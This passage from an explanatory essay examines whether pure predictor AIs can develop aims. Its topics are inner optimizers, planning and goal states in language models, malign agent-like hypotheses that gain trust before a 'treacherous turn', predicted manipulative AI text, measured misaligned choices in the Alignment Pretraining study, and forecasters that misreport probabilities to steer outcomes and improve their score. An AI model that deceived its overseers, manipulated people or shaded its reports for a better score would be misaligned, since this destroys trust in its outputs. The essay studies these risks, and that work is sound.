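A small model in the 2019 paper shows why varied tasks should favour search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Building in a search worth x bits costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

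(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose training has P = 100 units of optimization power, and building a search of strength x into the predictor uses f(x) = x² of them. With 4 kinds of situation, the best x is 2, so training uses 4 units on the search and 96 on working out responses in advance. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, and the search uses all 100 units. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions.

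They also list conditions that make an inner optimizer less likely to develop. A penalty on running time favours quick rules over search. Having no memory between steps also discourages search, because the network must finish its search before each output. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never reach a complete one.

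Even if training finds a search, it doesn't follow that the search aims at something in the world. An inner optimizer could instead be looking for the best calculation, like the guardian deciding what to simulate. The 2023 paper argues that prediction is such a simple objective that getting a network to adopt it is the easiest problem of this kind its authors know of. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors would be rare among those training could find. Neither argument rules out an unwanted aim, so it is worth looking inside actual networks.

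### Planning and goals in language models

A base language model is close to a pure predictor, because its developers trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models plan ahead. It used 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions and versions tuned to follow instructions. Each model received the first line of a rhyming couplet and wrote the second.

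The researchers calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Without this steering, the model Gemma2 9B ended a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The middle of the line changed along with the rhyme, so the model had been choosing words that led up to its ending. In another test, the researchers took couplets whose second lines the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the models fill in that word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

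So training for prediction produces planning, even in small models. This is compatible with honest prediction, because poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, and a model that predicts poems well has to do something similar. The planning also extends only to the end of the line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far models look ahead depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. Neither study tested whether the models had an aim outside the text.

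Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked directly for goals, which they defined as internal states that form before an action, allow different ways of carrying it out and last until it is finished. Their main model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found such a state for the next step in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text. Three tokens before the code for a step began, they could tell from this state what the step would do more than 90% of the time. When they copied the state into the model as it processed an unfinished program in another language, it carried out the same step there about nine times out of ten.

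The state lasted while the model wrote the code for a step, but the model didn't appear to store it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever remains. They could make the model switch to a different step by changing what the heads read from the prompt halfway through the current one. Models of this size also didn't reliably keep pursuing a goal when they met an obstacle.

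A goal that the model has to keep rereading disappears when the prompt is removed, so a guardian built this way wouldn't carry it from one question to the next. But software that keeps the same instructions in a model's prompt for months could preserve the goal for that long. The model had also been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone produces such states.

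Training a model to act can even make it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models tuned with human feedback became worse at predicting the next token in arbitrary documents. The paper suggests that these models write coherent long answers by following implicit blueprints, which concentrate probability on stretches of text that recur across answers. If so, the models gained some of their skill at acting by predicting a narrower range of text. That counts against the idea that better prediction and stronger goal pursuit always come together, although the models studied are now old.

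### Hypotheses that contain agents

A predictor without aims still has to weigh hypotheses about the world, and some of those may describe agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this worry for an idealized predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. The predictor drops the programs that contradict the data and takes a weighted average of the other programs' forecasts.

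*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of these programs will contain agents with preferences, because a few bits can specify a lawful universe and agents are likely to appear in some of those universes. The agents would try to influence the prior. If they worked out that someone in another universe was using it to make decisions, they could make their program's output match that person's data. The program would then keep its weight until the agents had it output a false forecast that served their purposes. They could do this without sending anything between universes, because a predictor that works out what a program will output also works out what the agents inside it choose.

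Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Maxwell's post, says the same danger applies to Bayesian predictors more generally. A hypothesis that is itself an intelligent agent can gain probability by predicting correctly until it reaches a "treacherous turn", when it makes a prediction designed to have irreversible effects.

Suppose the guardian's best ordinary theory gives a probability of 0.90 to each day's events on the grid, while an agent-like hypothesis gives them 0.99. The agent-like hypothesis starts with a millionth of the ordinary theory's weight. Each day multiplies the ratio of its weight to the ordinary theory's by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, so the two have equal weight after 145 days. The operators then ask about the trading system. The ordinary theory gives a 0.3 chance of a blackout and the agent-like hypothesis gives 0.01, so the guardian reports their average, about 0.155. A blackout in year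 twelve would discredit the agent-like hypothesis, but the operators would have signed the contract long before. Scientist AI also averages over rival theories, and its average would include the agent-like one.

One reply is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Christiano's setup ignores how much computation a program uses, and a program that simulates a civilization to forecast a power grid would use an enormous amount. A predictor that favours hypotheses requiring little computation would give such a program little weight. Kosoy's version requires less computation. She expects a sufficiently powerful predictor to consider the possibility that its world is a simulation run by somebody else. It would then need only to guess which predictions the people running the simulation want.

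*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* disputes the idealized case as well, claiming that malign programs don't make up the bulk of the prior. Both sides agree that the answer depends on how many bits each kind of program needs. An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and the place where the predictor gets its data. A malign one has to specify a universe with agents in it, a place where they can write their output and some reason for them to care about this predictor. If the malign program were 20 bits longer, it would start with about a millionth of the honest one's weight, but nobody has worked out the actual difference in length.

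### A predictor that doesn't recognize itself

Maxwell thinks a predictor would probably have no interest in its own forecasts. He calls such a system "dualist". Its model of the world might include a machine on the operators' desk that makes accurate forecasts, but the predictor would treat this machine like any other object. He thinks it would have to learn about itself from data, just as people have to study brains to learn how they work. Giving it an "ego", a special link between itself and the machine in its model, would probably take extra code. If a question depended on the machine's next forecast, the predictor would have to simulate the machine simulating itself, and so on without end. A practical system would stop and use a rough model.

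Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that an ego could arise without special code. A network that has learned how to make forecasts and must also describe the machine on the desk would hold much of the same information twice. Since training favours simple networks, he expected the two copies to merge. Maxwell answered that a predictor could use the same information for both tasks without identifying itself with the machine, just as someone can expect every stapler in an office to work the same way without thinking there is only one stapler.

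Lukas Finnveden attributed his disagreement with Maxwell to how the developers train the predictor. On a fixed set of past questions, its forecasts can't affect the answers used to score it, so a dualist predictor loses no accuracy by ignoring its own influence. If the developers instead release the forecasts, wait for the outcomes and train on them, the training favours versions of the predictor that account for their own influence. Maxwell said this second method sounded more like reinforcement learning and wasn't the design he had in mind.

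Kosoy's objection would apply even to a fully dualist guardian. The agents in her hypotheses have their own reasons to influence the forecast, whether or not the guardian recognizes itself.

### Documents from a future with powerful AIs

The future that the guardian has to forecast may contain powerful AIs, and some of them may be hostile. Suppose the operators ask a language model to continue a report, dated 2046, on how the grid survived the past twenty years. To continue it well, the model has to estimate who would have written such a report. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 paper that the author might be an AI, especially if the report is very good. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. A malign AI that expected people to consult predictors could publish text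 designed to manipulate them. The model would then write its best guess at that text, without itself aiming to manipulate anyone.

The more unusual a requested report is, the more likely a predictive model is to attribute it to a malign superintelligence. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists, and assumes that it could make any document appear. If people have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the report, the chance that the superintelligence wrote it is about 1%. If people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance, it rises to about 91%.

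The operators could describe a world where AI progress has stopped, for example because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. But a malign AI might already exist in that world and have faked the evidence of the disaster, so an unlikely description can raise the risk. They could split the work into many smaller and more plausible requests, but if each had an independent 1% chance of returning a malign AI's text, about one request in every hundred would be expected to do so. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, though a malign AI might get people to write for it. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect this approach to work for models of arbitrarily high ability.

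A model might also fail to predict the future at all. In the same researchers' experiments, GPT-3.5 often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic. They concluded, with little confidence, that it treated text about the future as fiction. If asked for the 2046 report, such a model would write what somebody today might imagine, which is safer but useless as a forecast. The researchers suggest training on texts in date order, so that the model always has to predict text later than anything it has seen.

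What a model expects of AIs also depends on what it has read about them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. These are the results for base models, before any training as assistants:

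| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so the 45% doesn't show that the model has a goal of gaining power. But if software lets the model act as the assistant, the predicted choice becomes the actual one. The spread between 51% and 9% also matters for a guardian that only forecasts, because real AI systems were the same whichever documents the researchers added. Both figures can't be good estimates of how those systems behave.

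A simulated agent may be less competent than the agent it imitates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that such agents can act as if somebody less competent will choose their later moves. An expert operator might shut down half the power grid for a repair because she knows she can restart it. A model imitating her has learned from operators of mixed ability, so it may avoid the shutdown in case a weaker operator has to restart the grid. Further training on the model's own outputs addresses this problem and is central to how developers turn predictors into assistants, but developers of a predictor-only guardian could leave it out.

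A predictor can usually represent a hostile AI's plan without carrying it out. If the guardian predicts that the trading system would lock out its operators during a crisis, and outputs only a probability, the operators still have their controls. But when the predicted action is itself a piece of text, predicting it can have the same effect as taking it. If the hostile AI would send the operators a manipulative message, showing them an accurate prediction of that message can manipulate them just as well. An accurate prediction of harmful code can likewise do harm if somebody runs it. A single probability can convey almost nothing of such a message, though an agent-like hypothesis could still push the probability up or down.

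## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a bare probability can be a performative prediction, because people act on it. If grid operators read a forecast that gives a blackout a probability of 0.3 and keep their reserve plants open, they make a blackout less likely. But investors who read the same forecast may refuse to finance new power plants on a grid they think is failing, which makes one more likely.

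A self-fulfilling forecast causes the event it predicts, while a self-defeating forecast makes that event less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission.

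### Bank runs and forecasts that merely come true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He illustrated it with a parable about a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and some depositors take out their money. Other depositors see this and do the same. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails.

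Banks also fail because they are insolvent, and then the depositors' belief only reflects the facts. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates the two cases by asking what would have happened if the depositors had believed otherwise. A sound bank would have survived, while an insolvent one would have failed anyway. Biggs adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened, as depositors do when they bring down a sound bank and think it was already failing. He doesn't count the British convention of driving on the left, because drivers know that they keep left only because they expect others to.

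King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call a prediction self-fulfilling if somebody finds it credible enough to use and the effects of that use bring about the predicted outcome. The prediction need not involve a false belief or a misunderstanding, and the outcome might have happened anyway. Suppose a regulator's forecast that a bank will fail starts a run that closes the bank on Monday. If the bank would otherwise have survived, King and Mertens call the forecast "transformative". If a hidden fraud would have closed the bank on Friday, they call the forecast "operative", because the run still caused the failure that took place. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. If the fraud closes the bank on Sunday, before any depositor can withdraw money, the forecast is correct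 but not self-fulfilling.

A forecast can also change the record of an event without changing the event. King and Mertens give the example of software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send more patrols there and record more of the crime already happening, so the recorded crime rate rises to match the prediction. Similarly, grid operators who expect a bad year might start logging brief local outages they used to ignore.

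### Whether a public forecast can be correct

If a forecast changes the outcome, it isn't obvious that a published forecast can ever be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts can't be. He thought that an authoritative forecast is necessarily invalidated because it changes what businesses do, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on an eclipse. The philosopher Karl Popper later called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy that he will kill his father. As a result, he grows up not knowing his father and kills him.

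In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this kind of argument in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts. Simon considered voters who join the predicted winner and voters who rally to the predicted loser. All three accepted that forecasts influence outcomes, and asked whether a forecaster could allow for that influence in advance and publish a number that would still be correct after everybody had reacted.

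For a single probability the proof is short. Let f(p) be the true chance of the event after a forecaster has announced the probability p. This rule is the reaction function. If the forecaster announces 0, the true chance can't be lower than that, and if the forecaster announces 1, it can't be higher. Now suppose that f is continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps. As the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the true chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so somewhere the two must be equal. At that point

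f(p) = p,

and the forecast is still correct after its publication. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe Simon's version of the argument as a drawing. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without either lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

The proof fails if the reaction has a jump. Suppose the operators will sign the trading contract only if the forecast chance of a blackout is below 0.25. The true chance is 0.4 if they sign and 0.05 if they don't. Every forecast below 0.25 is too low, and every other forecast is too high, so no correct public forecast exists. A large crowd is less likely to cause this problem, because its members react at different thresholds and the jumps average out.

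Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of public forecasting are the same as those of private forecasting, where the forecast is not published. Palacio-Vera thinks this holds only where enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. When people do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, a public forecast can be correct even if no private one could be. The forecaster's main problem is then to be believed, because a forecast that everyone believes creates the outcome.

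### Retraining a forecaster on what happened

A forecaster can reach a fixed point without knowing the reaction function. Suppose an agency publishes a probability that a typical small bank will fail within the year, and the true chance is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If the agency announced no risk, 20% of the banks would still fail. The 0.6 in f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p measures how strongly depositors react. Setting f(p) equal to p gives p = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so 0.5 is the only forecast that stays correct after the agency publishes it.

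The agency's model starts out too pessimistic, with an announced forecast of 0.9. Frightened depositors withdraw their money, and 74% of the banks fail. The developers retrain the model on that year's results, so the next announced forecast is 0.74, and 64.4% of the banks fail. The forecasts after that are 0.644 and 0.586, and they keep falling towards 0.5. Each retraining cuts the gap between the forecast and 0.5 by 40%.

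The model influences the world at every step, but it has no goal. Retraining would produce the same sequence even if somebody decided that bank failures were good. The sequence can also go in an unwelcome direction. If the model had started at 0.1, only 26% of the banks would have failed in the first year. Retraining would then have raised the forecast to 0.26, 0.356 and 0.414, and more banks would have failed each year because the forecasts were getting more accurate.

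Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this kind of feedback into machine learning in 2020. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their review of the field. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this source with a "distribution map", which gives the data that will arise once people use a particular model. In the bank example, the map takes each announcement p to a population of banks in which a share f(p) fails.

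A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would leave it unchanged. The forecast of 0.5 is stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upwards strongly enough as the model moves away from its best setting, by at least an amount γ. The slope of the loss may change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. And the data may shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, where

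ε < γ / β.

Each retraining then cuts the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For the banks and the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, which gives the 60% in the example. If any of the three conditions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the road that their navigation system predicts will be fastest, and so block it. Suppose the chance of a jam on a side road is f(p) = 1 − p, where p is the chance the system announces. If the system announces 0.9, drivers stay away and the chance falls to 0.1. After retraining, the system announces 0.1, drivers take the side road and the chance rises to 0.9. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but retraining never reaches it, because ε equals 1 here and each new forecast overshoots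 0.5 by as much as the previous one missed it.

The basic framework also assumes that the same model always gets the same reaction, whatever happened before. Depositors who lived through a year in which 74% of banks failed would probably react differently to the next forecast. Researchers have since extended the framework to environments where the reaction also depends on past events.

### Learning the world or steering it

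A stable forecast need not have the best score. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces. To find it, one has to compare each possible model in the world that it would create. For the banks, the comparison looks like this:

| Announced chance of failure | Banks that then fail | Gap between forecast and result | Expected Brier loss |
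|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.16 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 0.16 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The only correct forecast, 0.5, has the highest loss. Announcing it gives each bank an even chance of failing, which is the hardest kind of event to predict. If the agency announces 0 or 1 instead, it misstates the risk by 0.2, but it also makes the banks' fates more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the misstatement raises it. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for directly minimizing the loss a model has after deployment.

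The gap between the fixed point and the forecast with the lowest loss depends on how strongly people react. If depositors reacted less, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the fixed point would still be 0.5 and would also have the lowest loss. In this family of examples, the fixed point stops having the lowest loss when the number multiplying p passes 0.5. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) works through a similar case in which retraining converges to the stable model, which has the highest loss after deployment.

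Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a general conclusion, which is that a forecaster can reduce its error in two ways. It can learn, which means fitting the world as it is, or it can steer, which means pushing the world into a state where errors are smaller. They separate the two by writing the loss of a new model as the sum of its loss on present data and the change in that loss once people react to it:

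loss after deployment = loss on present data + change caused by deployment.

Suppose the agency now announces 0.5 and half the banks fail. Switching to an announcement of 1 would look like a poor choice on present data, where its loss would be 0.5. But depositors would react to the new announcement, 80% of the banks would fail, and the loss would fall to 0.2. Deploying the announcement therefore changes its loss by −0.3, entirely through steering.

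Ordinary retraining uses only the learning term. When the agency's model moved from 0.9 to 0.74, its loss on the existing data fell from 0.218 to 0.192. Then the depositors reacted to the new forecast and the loss rose to 0.238, higher than before the retraining. Retraining could not account for this reaction because the training data were already fixed. A developer who tried many models on the public and kept the one with the lowest loss would be selecting on both terms, so a better score could come from steering.

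Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Anyone can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, showing that a model is optimal requires knowing how each other model would have performed in the world it would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it helps create never contradict it.

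How much a forecast can steer people also depends on who makes it. When a recommendation system displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A small website can influence only its few visitors this way, while a dominant platform can change what a whole population watches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A guardian would have a great deal of performative power if governments and markets all followed its warnings, whatever its designers intended.

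### Several correct forecasts

The bank example has one fixed point because depositors react in proportion to the forecast. In a real run, people may ignore a small risk and panic at a large one. Suppose the chance of failure stays at 0.1 for any forecast up to 0.3 and at 0.9 for any forecast from 0.7 upwards. In between it rises in a straight line,

f(p) = 0.1 + 2(p − 0.3).

There are now three correct forecasts. If the agency announces 0.1, one bank in ten fails, and if it announces 0.9, nine in ten fail. A forecast of 0.5 would also be correct, but the agency could hardly keep it there. Retraining moves a model that starts at 0.55 to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9, and one that starts at 0.45 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.1. The condition for convergence to a single model fails because, in the middle range, depositors' reactions change the failure rate by twice the change in the forecast.

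The agency can't tell from the data whether to announce 0.1 or 0.9, though the choice determines whether 80 banks in every hundred survive. Each forecast is exactly right once published, and each has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. More data collected while the agency announces 0.9 would only confirm 0.9. Even if the agency knew the reaction function completely, it would learn only that both forecasts are correct.

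Something has to determine that choice, even if nobody notices. In the retraining example it was the model's starting value, which may have been an accident of the first data set. The agency could adopt a rule, such as announcing the correct forecast with the fewest failures. Most people would approve of this rule, but it gives the system a preference about outcomes. If a different outcome counted as good, the agency would choose a different forecast, so by that test it is an optimizer, even though it only publishes true forecasts. A rule that ignores consequences would avoid this preference, but the forecast it selected would still affect how many banks fail. For example, LawZero's researchers suggested choosing the prediction that commits the system to least. Here that would presumably be 0.5, which would make half the banks fail.

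Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to this influence, using terms from Donal Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, the influence can be good, and developers may use it for good ends. On the "mitigation" view, developers should model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. Appraisal lets values shape a forecast in ways that may undermine its credibility, and mitigation may give up real benefits. Mitigation has a further problem in the bank example, because a forecaster who has corrected perfectly for the depositors' reactions still has three answers to choose from.

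### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

A doctor's forecast can be self-fulfilling when a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies whether or not the prognosis was right. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often patients whose life support was withdrawn might have recovered. They used the records of 2,391 adults treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 were discharged still unresponsive or declared brain-dead.

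The other 1,431 patients had died in ways that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have held back some treatments. Three or four specialists from a group of 38 reviewed each case with the original brain scans and recordings, and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if treatment had continued.

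At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 of the 1,431 cases (64%), and all of them did in 227 cases (16%). At least one specialist put it at 10% or more in 203 cases (14%).

These estimates are opinions about what would have happened, so they can't show how many patients would have lived. One optimistic specialist was enough to put a case among the 913, and the typical estimate was below 1%. But the specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. In nearly half the cases, they also disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%. The study is good evidence that the recorded deaths don't confirm the prognoses, but it gives only a weak indication of how many were wrong.

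Hospitals can't correct a mistaken prognosis in the usual way when it leads them to withdraw treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man called Hans, whose doctors and family reasonably decide to withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis. Hans then dies, so nobody will find out if the prognosis was mistaken. He also goes into the records as another patient with those test results who didn't recover, and doctors or software may rely on those records for the next patient.

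King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem in general because they hide mistakes, even when the outcome isn't especially bad. People normally discover a mistake because a prediction fails. A self-fulfilling prediction succeeds, so it gives no error signal to a person or to a machine that learns from its errors. The mistake is typically what King and Mertens call a process mistake, in which forecasters treat something as beyond their influence when their own forecast affects it. It is hard to hold anyone responsible, because nobody meant to cause the outcome and everyone can point to an accurate forecast. The uncorrected mistake then affects later forecasts. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the concern to forecasts that didn't change the outcome, because they also get in the way of learning.

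Checking a model's accuracy after deployment can make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this mathematically and in simulations, without patient data. In its main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

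As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 before the new policy to 0.71 afterwards because 20 more patients with fast tumours die, which widens the difference in survival between the model's two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues did not assume extreme treatment effects in their simulations, yet they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

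A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, would reveal a change, since the model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's treatment, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only where it made no difference. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new version would predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would go on surviving. The retrained model would be stable and perfectly calibrated, but it would have learned from the outcomes of patients harmed by the original model's use.

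Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so the proofs show that such harm is possible, not how common it is. They recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives the model to only some caregivers, chosen at random. If those caregivers' patients do worse than the others, the model is harmful, however accurate it looks. A guardian that forecasts one continent's blackouts would be much harder to test this way, because there is no second continent with the same grid to leave without forecasts.

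## When a better score comes from steering the outcome

Retraining fitted the bank model and the hospital model to outcomes that their own earlier forecasts had influenced, but nobody rewarded either model for that influence. A predictor that chose its forecasts to maximize its expected score could report a number that differed from its best estimate, because reporting that number would make the outcome easier to predict.

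### Why the honest forecast loses

If announcing p changes the chance of an event to f(p), the expected Brier loss is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The right-hand term is still the penalty for misreporting, but the uncertainty in the event, on the left, now depends on the announcement. For the banks whose depositors react according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the two terms add up to

0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

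As before, the honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest loss, and announcements of 0 and 1 have the lowest. If the agency moves its announcement away from 0.5 by d, the failure rate moves by 0.6d. The penalty rises by 0.16d², but the uncertainty falls by 0.36d², so exaggerating by any amount lowers the loss.

A slightly dishonest forecast can usually score better than the honest one. Suppose the honest forecast of a blackout is 0.3, and announcing 0.4 instead changes the true chance by only 0.02. The chance rises if investors react by abandoning the risky grid, and falls if operators react by opening reserve plants.

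| Who reacts | f(p) | Honest forecast | Forecast with the lowest loss | True chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.24 + 0.2p | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Operators | 0.36 − 0.2p | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Investors, on a worse grid | 0.56 + 0.2p | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

When the honest forecast is 0.3, a predictor that minimizes its loss will understate the risk to investors and overstate it to operators. Both misstatements make a blackout slightly less likely. On the worse grid, it exaggerates the risk to investors and makes a blackout more likely. In all three cases it lowers its expected loss by moving the true chance of a blackout away from 0.5, though the first two could look like attempts to protect the grid. The gain is small, since understating the risk to investors lowers the expected loss only from 0.210 to 0.207, but a predictor that reliably minimizes its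 loss would take it.

### How far the best forecast can stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They assumed a forecaster that knows the reaction function and maximizes its expected score. They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function makes a dishonest forecast score better. This holds even if people react weakly enough that only one correct forecast exists.

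Such cases aren't rare. If nature draws the reaction function at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post on which the paper is based, gives a short derivation for a single probability. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true chance is p, let g be the slope of G, and let g′ be the slope of g. At the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1,

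p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly people react to a small change in the announcement, and the ratio g/g′ depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score the ratio is p − 0.5. The error can therefore be zero only if people don't react to small changes around that forecast or if the forecast is exactly 0.5. A slight change in people's behaviour would destroy either coincidence. (The formula also holds at the worst forecast, which is how the banks' 0.5 satisfies it.)

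The same formula limits the error. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that if changing the announced probability never moves the true probability by more than L times the change, the forecast that scores best under the Brier score is wrong by at most L/2. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the limit is about 0.22L, or about 5 percentage points when L = 0.25.

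The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so it never rewards announcing 0 or 1 for the banks. The announcements that score best are about 0.165 and 0.835, which lead to failure rates of 30% and 70%. These forecasts are still wrong by 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for the best forecasts under the Brier score.

In principle, designers can make the error as small as they like when there are only two outcomes, by choosing a rule for which g/g′ is tiny everywhere. For g(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K. With K = 60, the highest-scoring announcement about the banks is 0.525, and 51.5% of them fail. The drawback is that the incentive to be accurate is very strong at some probabilities and almost absent at others. Under this rule, a small misreport lowers the expected score about ten trillion times as much when the true chance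 is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the penalties for misreporting vary exponentially under every rule that limits the error this tightly. They point out that an AI trained on such a rule might predict much worse in the range where mistakes are only lightly penalized.

Even extreme scoring rules don't help when a forecast gives probabilities for three or more outcomes, such as a normal year, a local outage and a continental blackout for the grid. For any given strength of reaction to the forecast, every proper scoring rule still allows an error of at least a certain size, and that size shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

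Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the forecast with the best Brier score for 948 of them. On average, that forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. Real reactions may be weaker or far less regular, so this result shows only that the error isn't necessarily negligible. One yes-or-no forecast probably has little effect on the world, but the effects of many forecasts can add up.

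### A preference for predictable worlds

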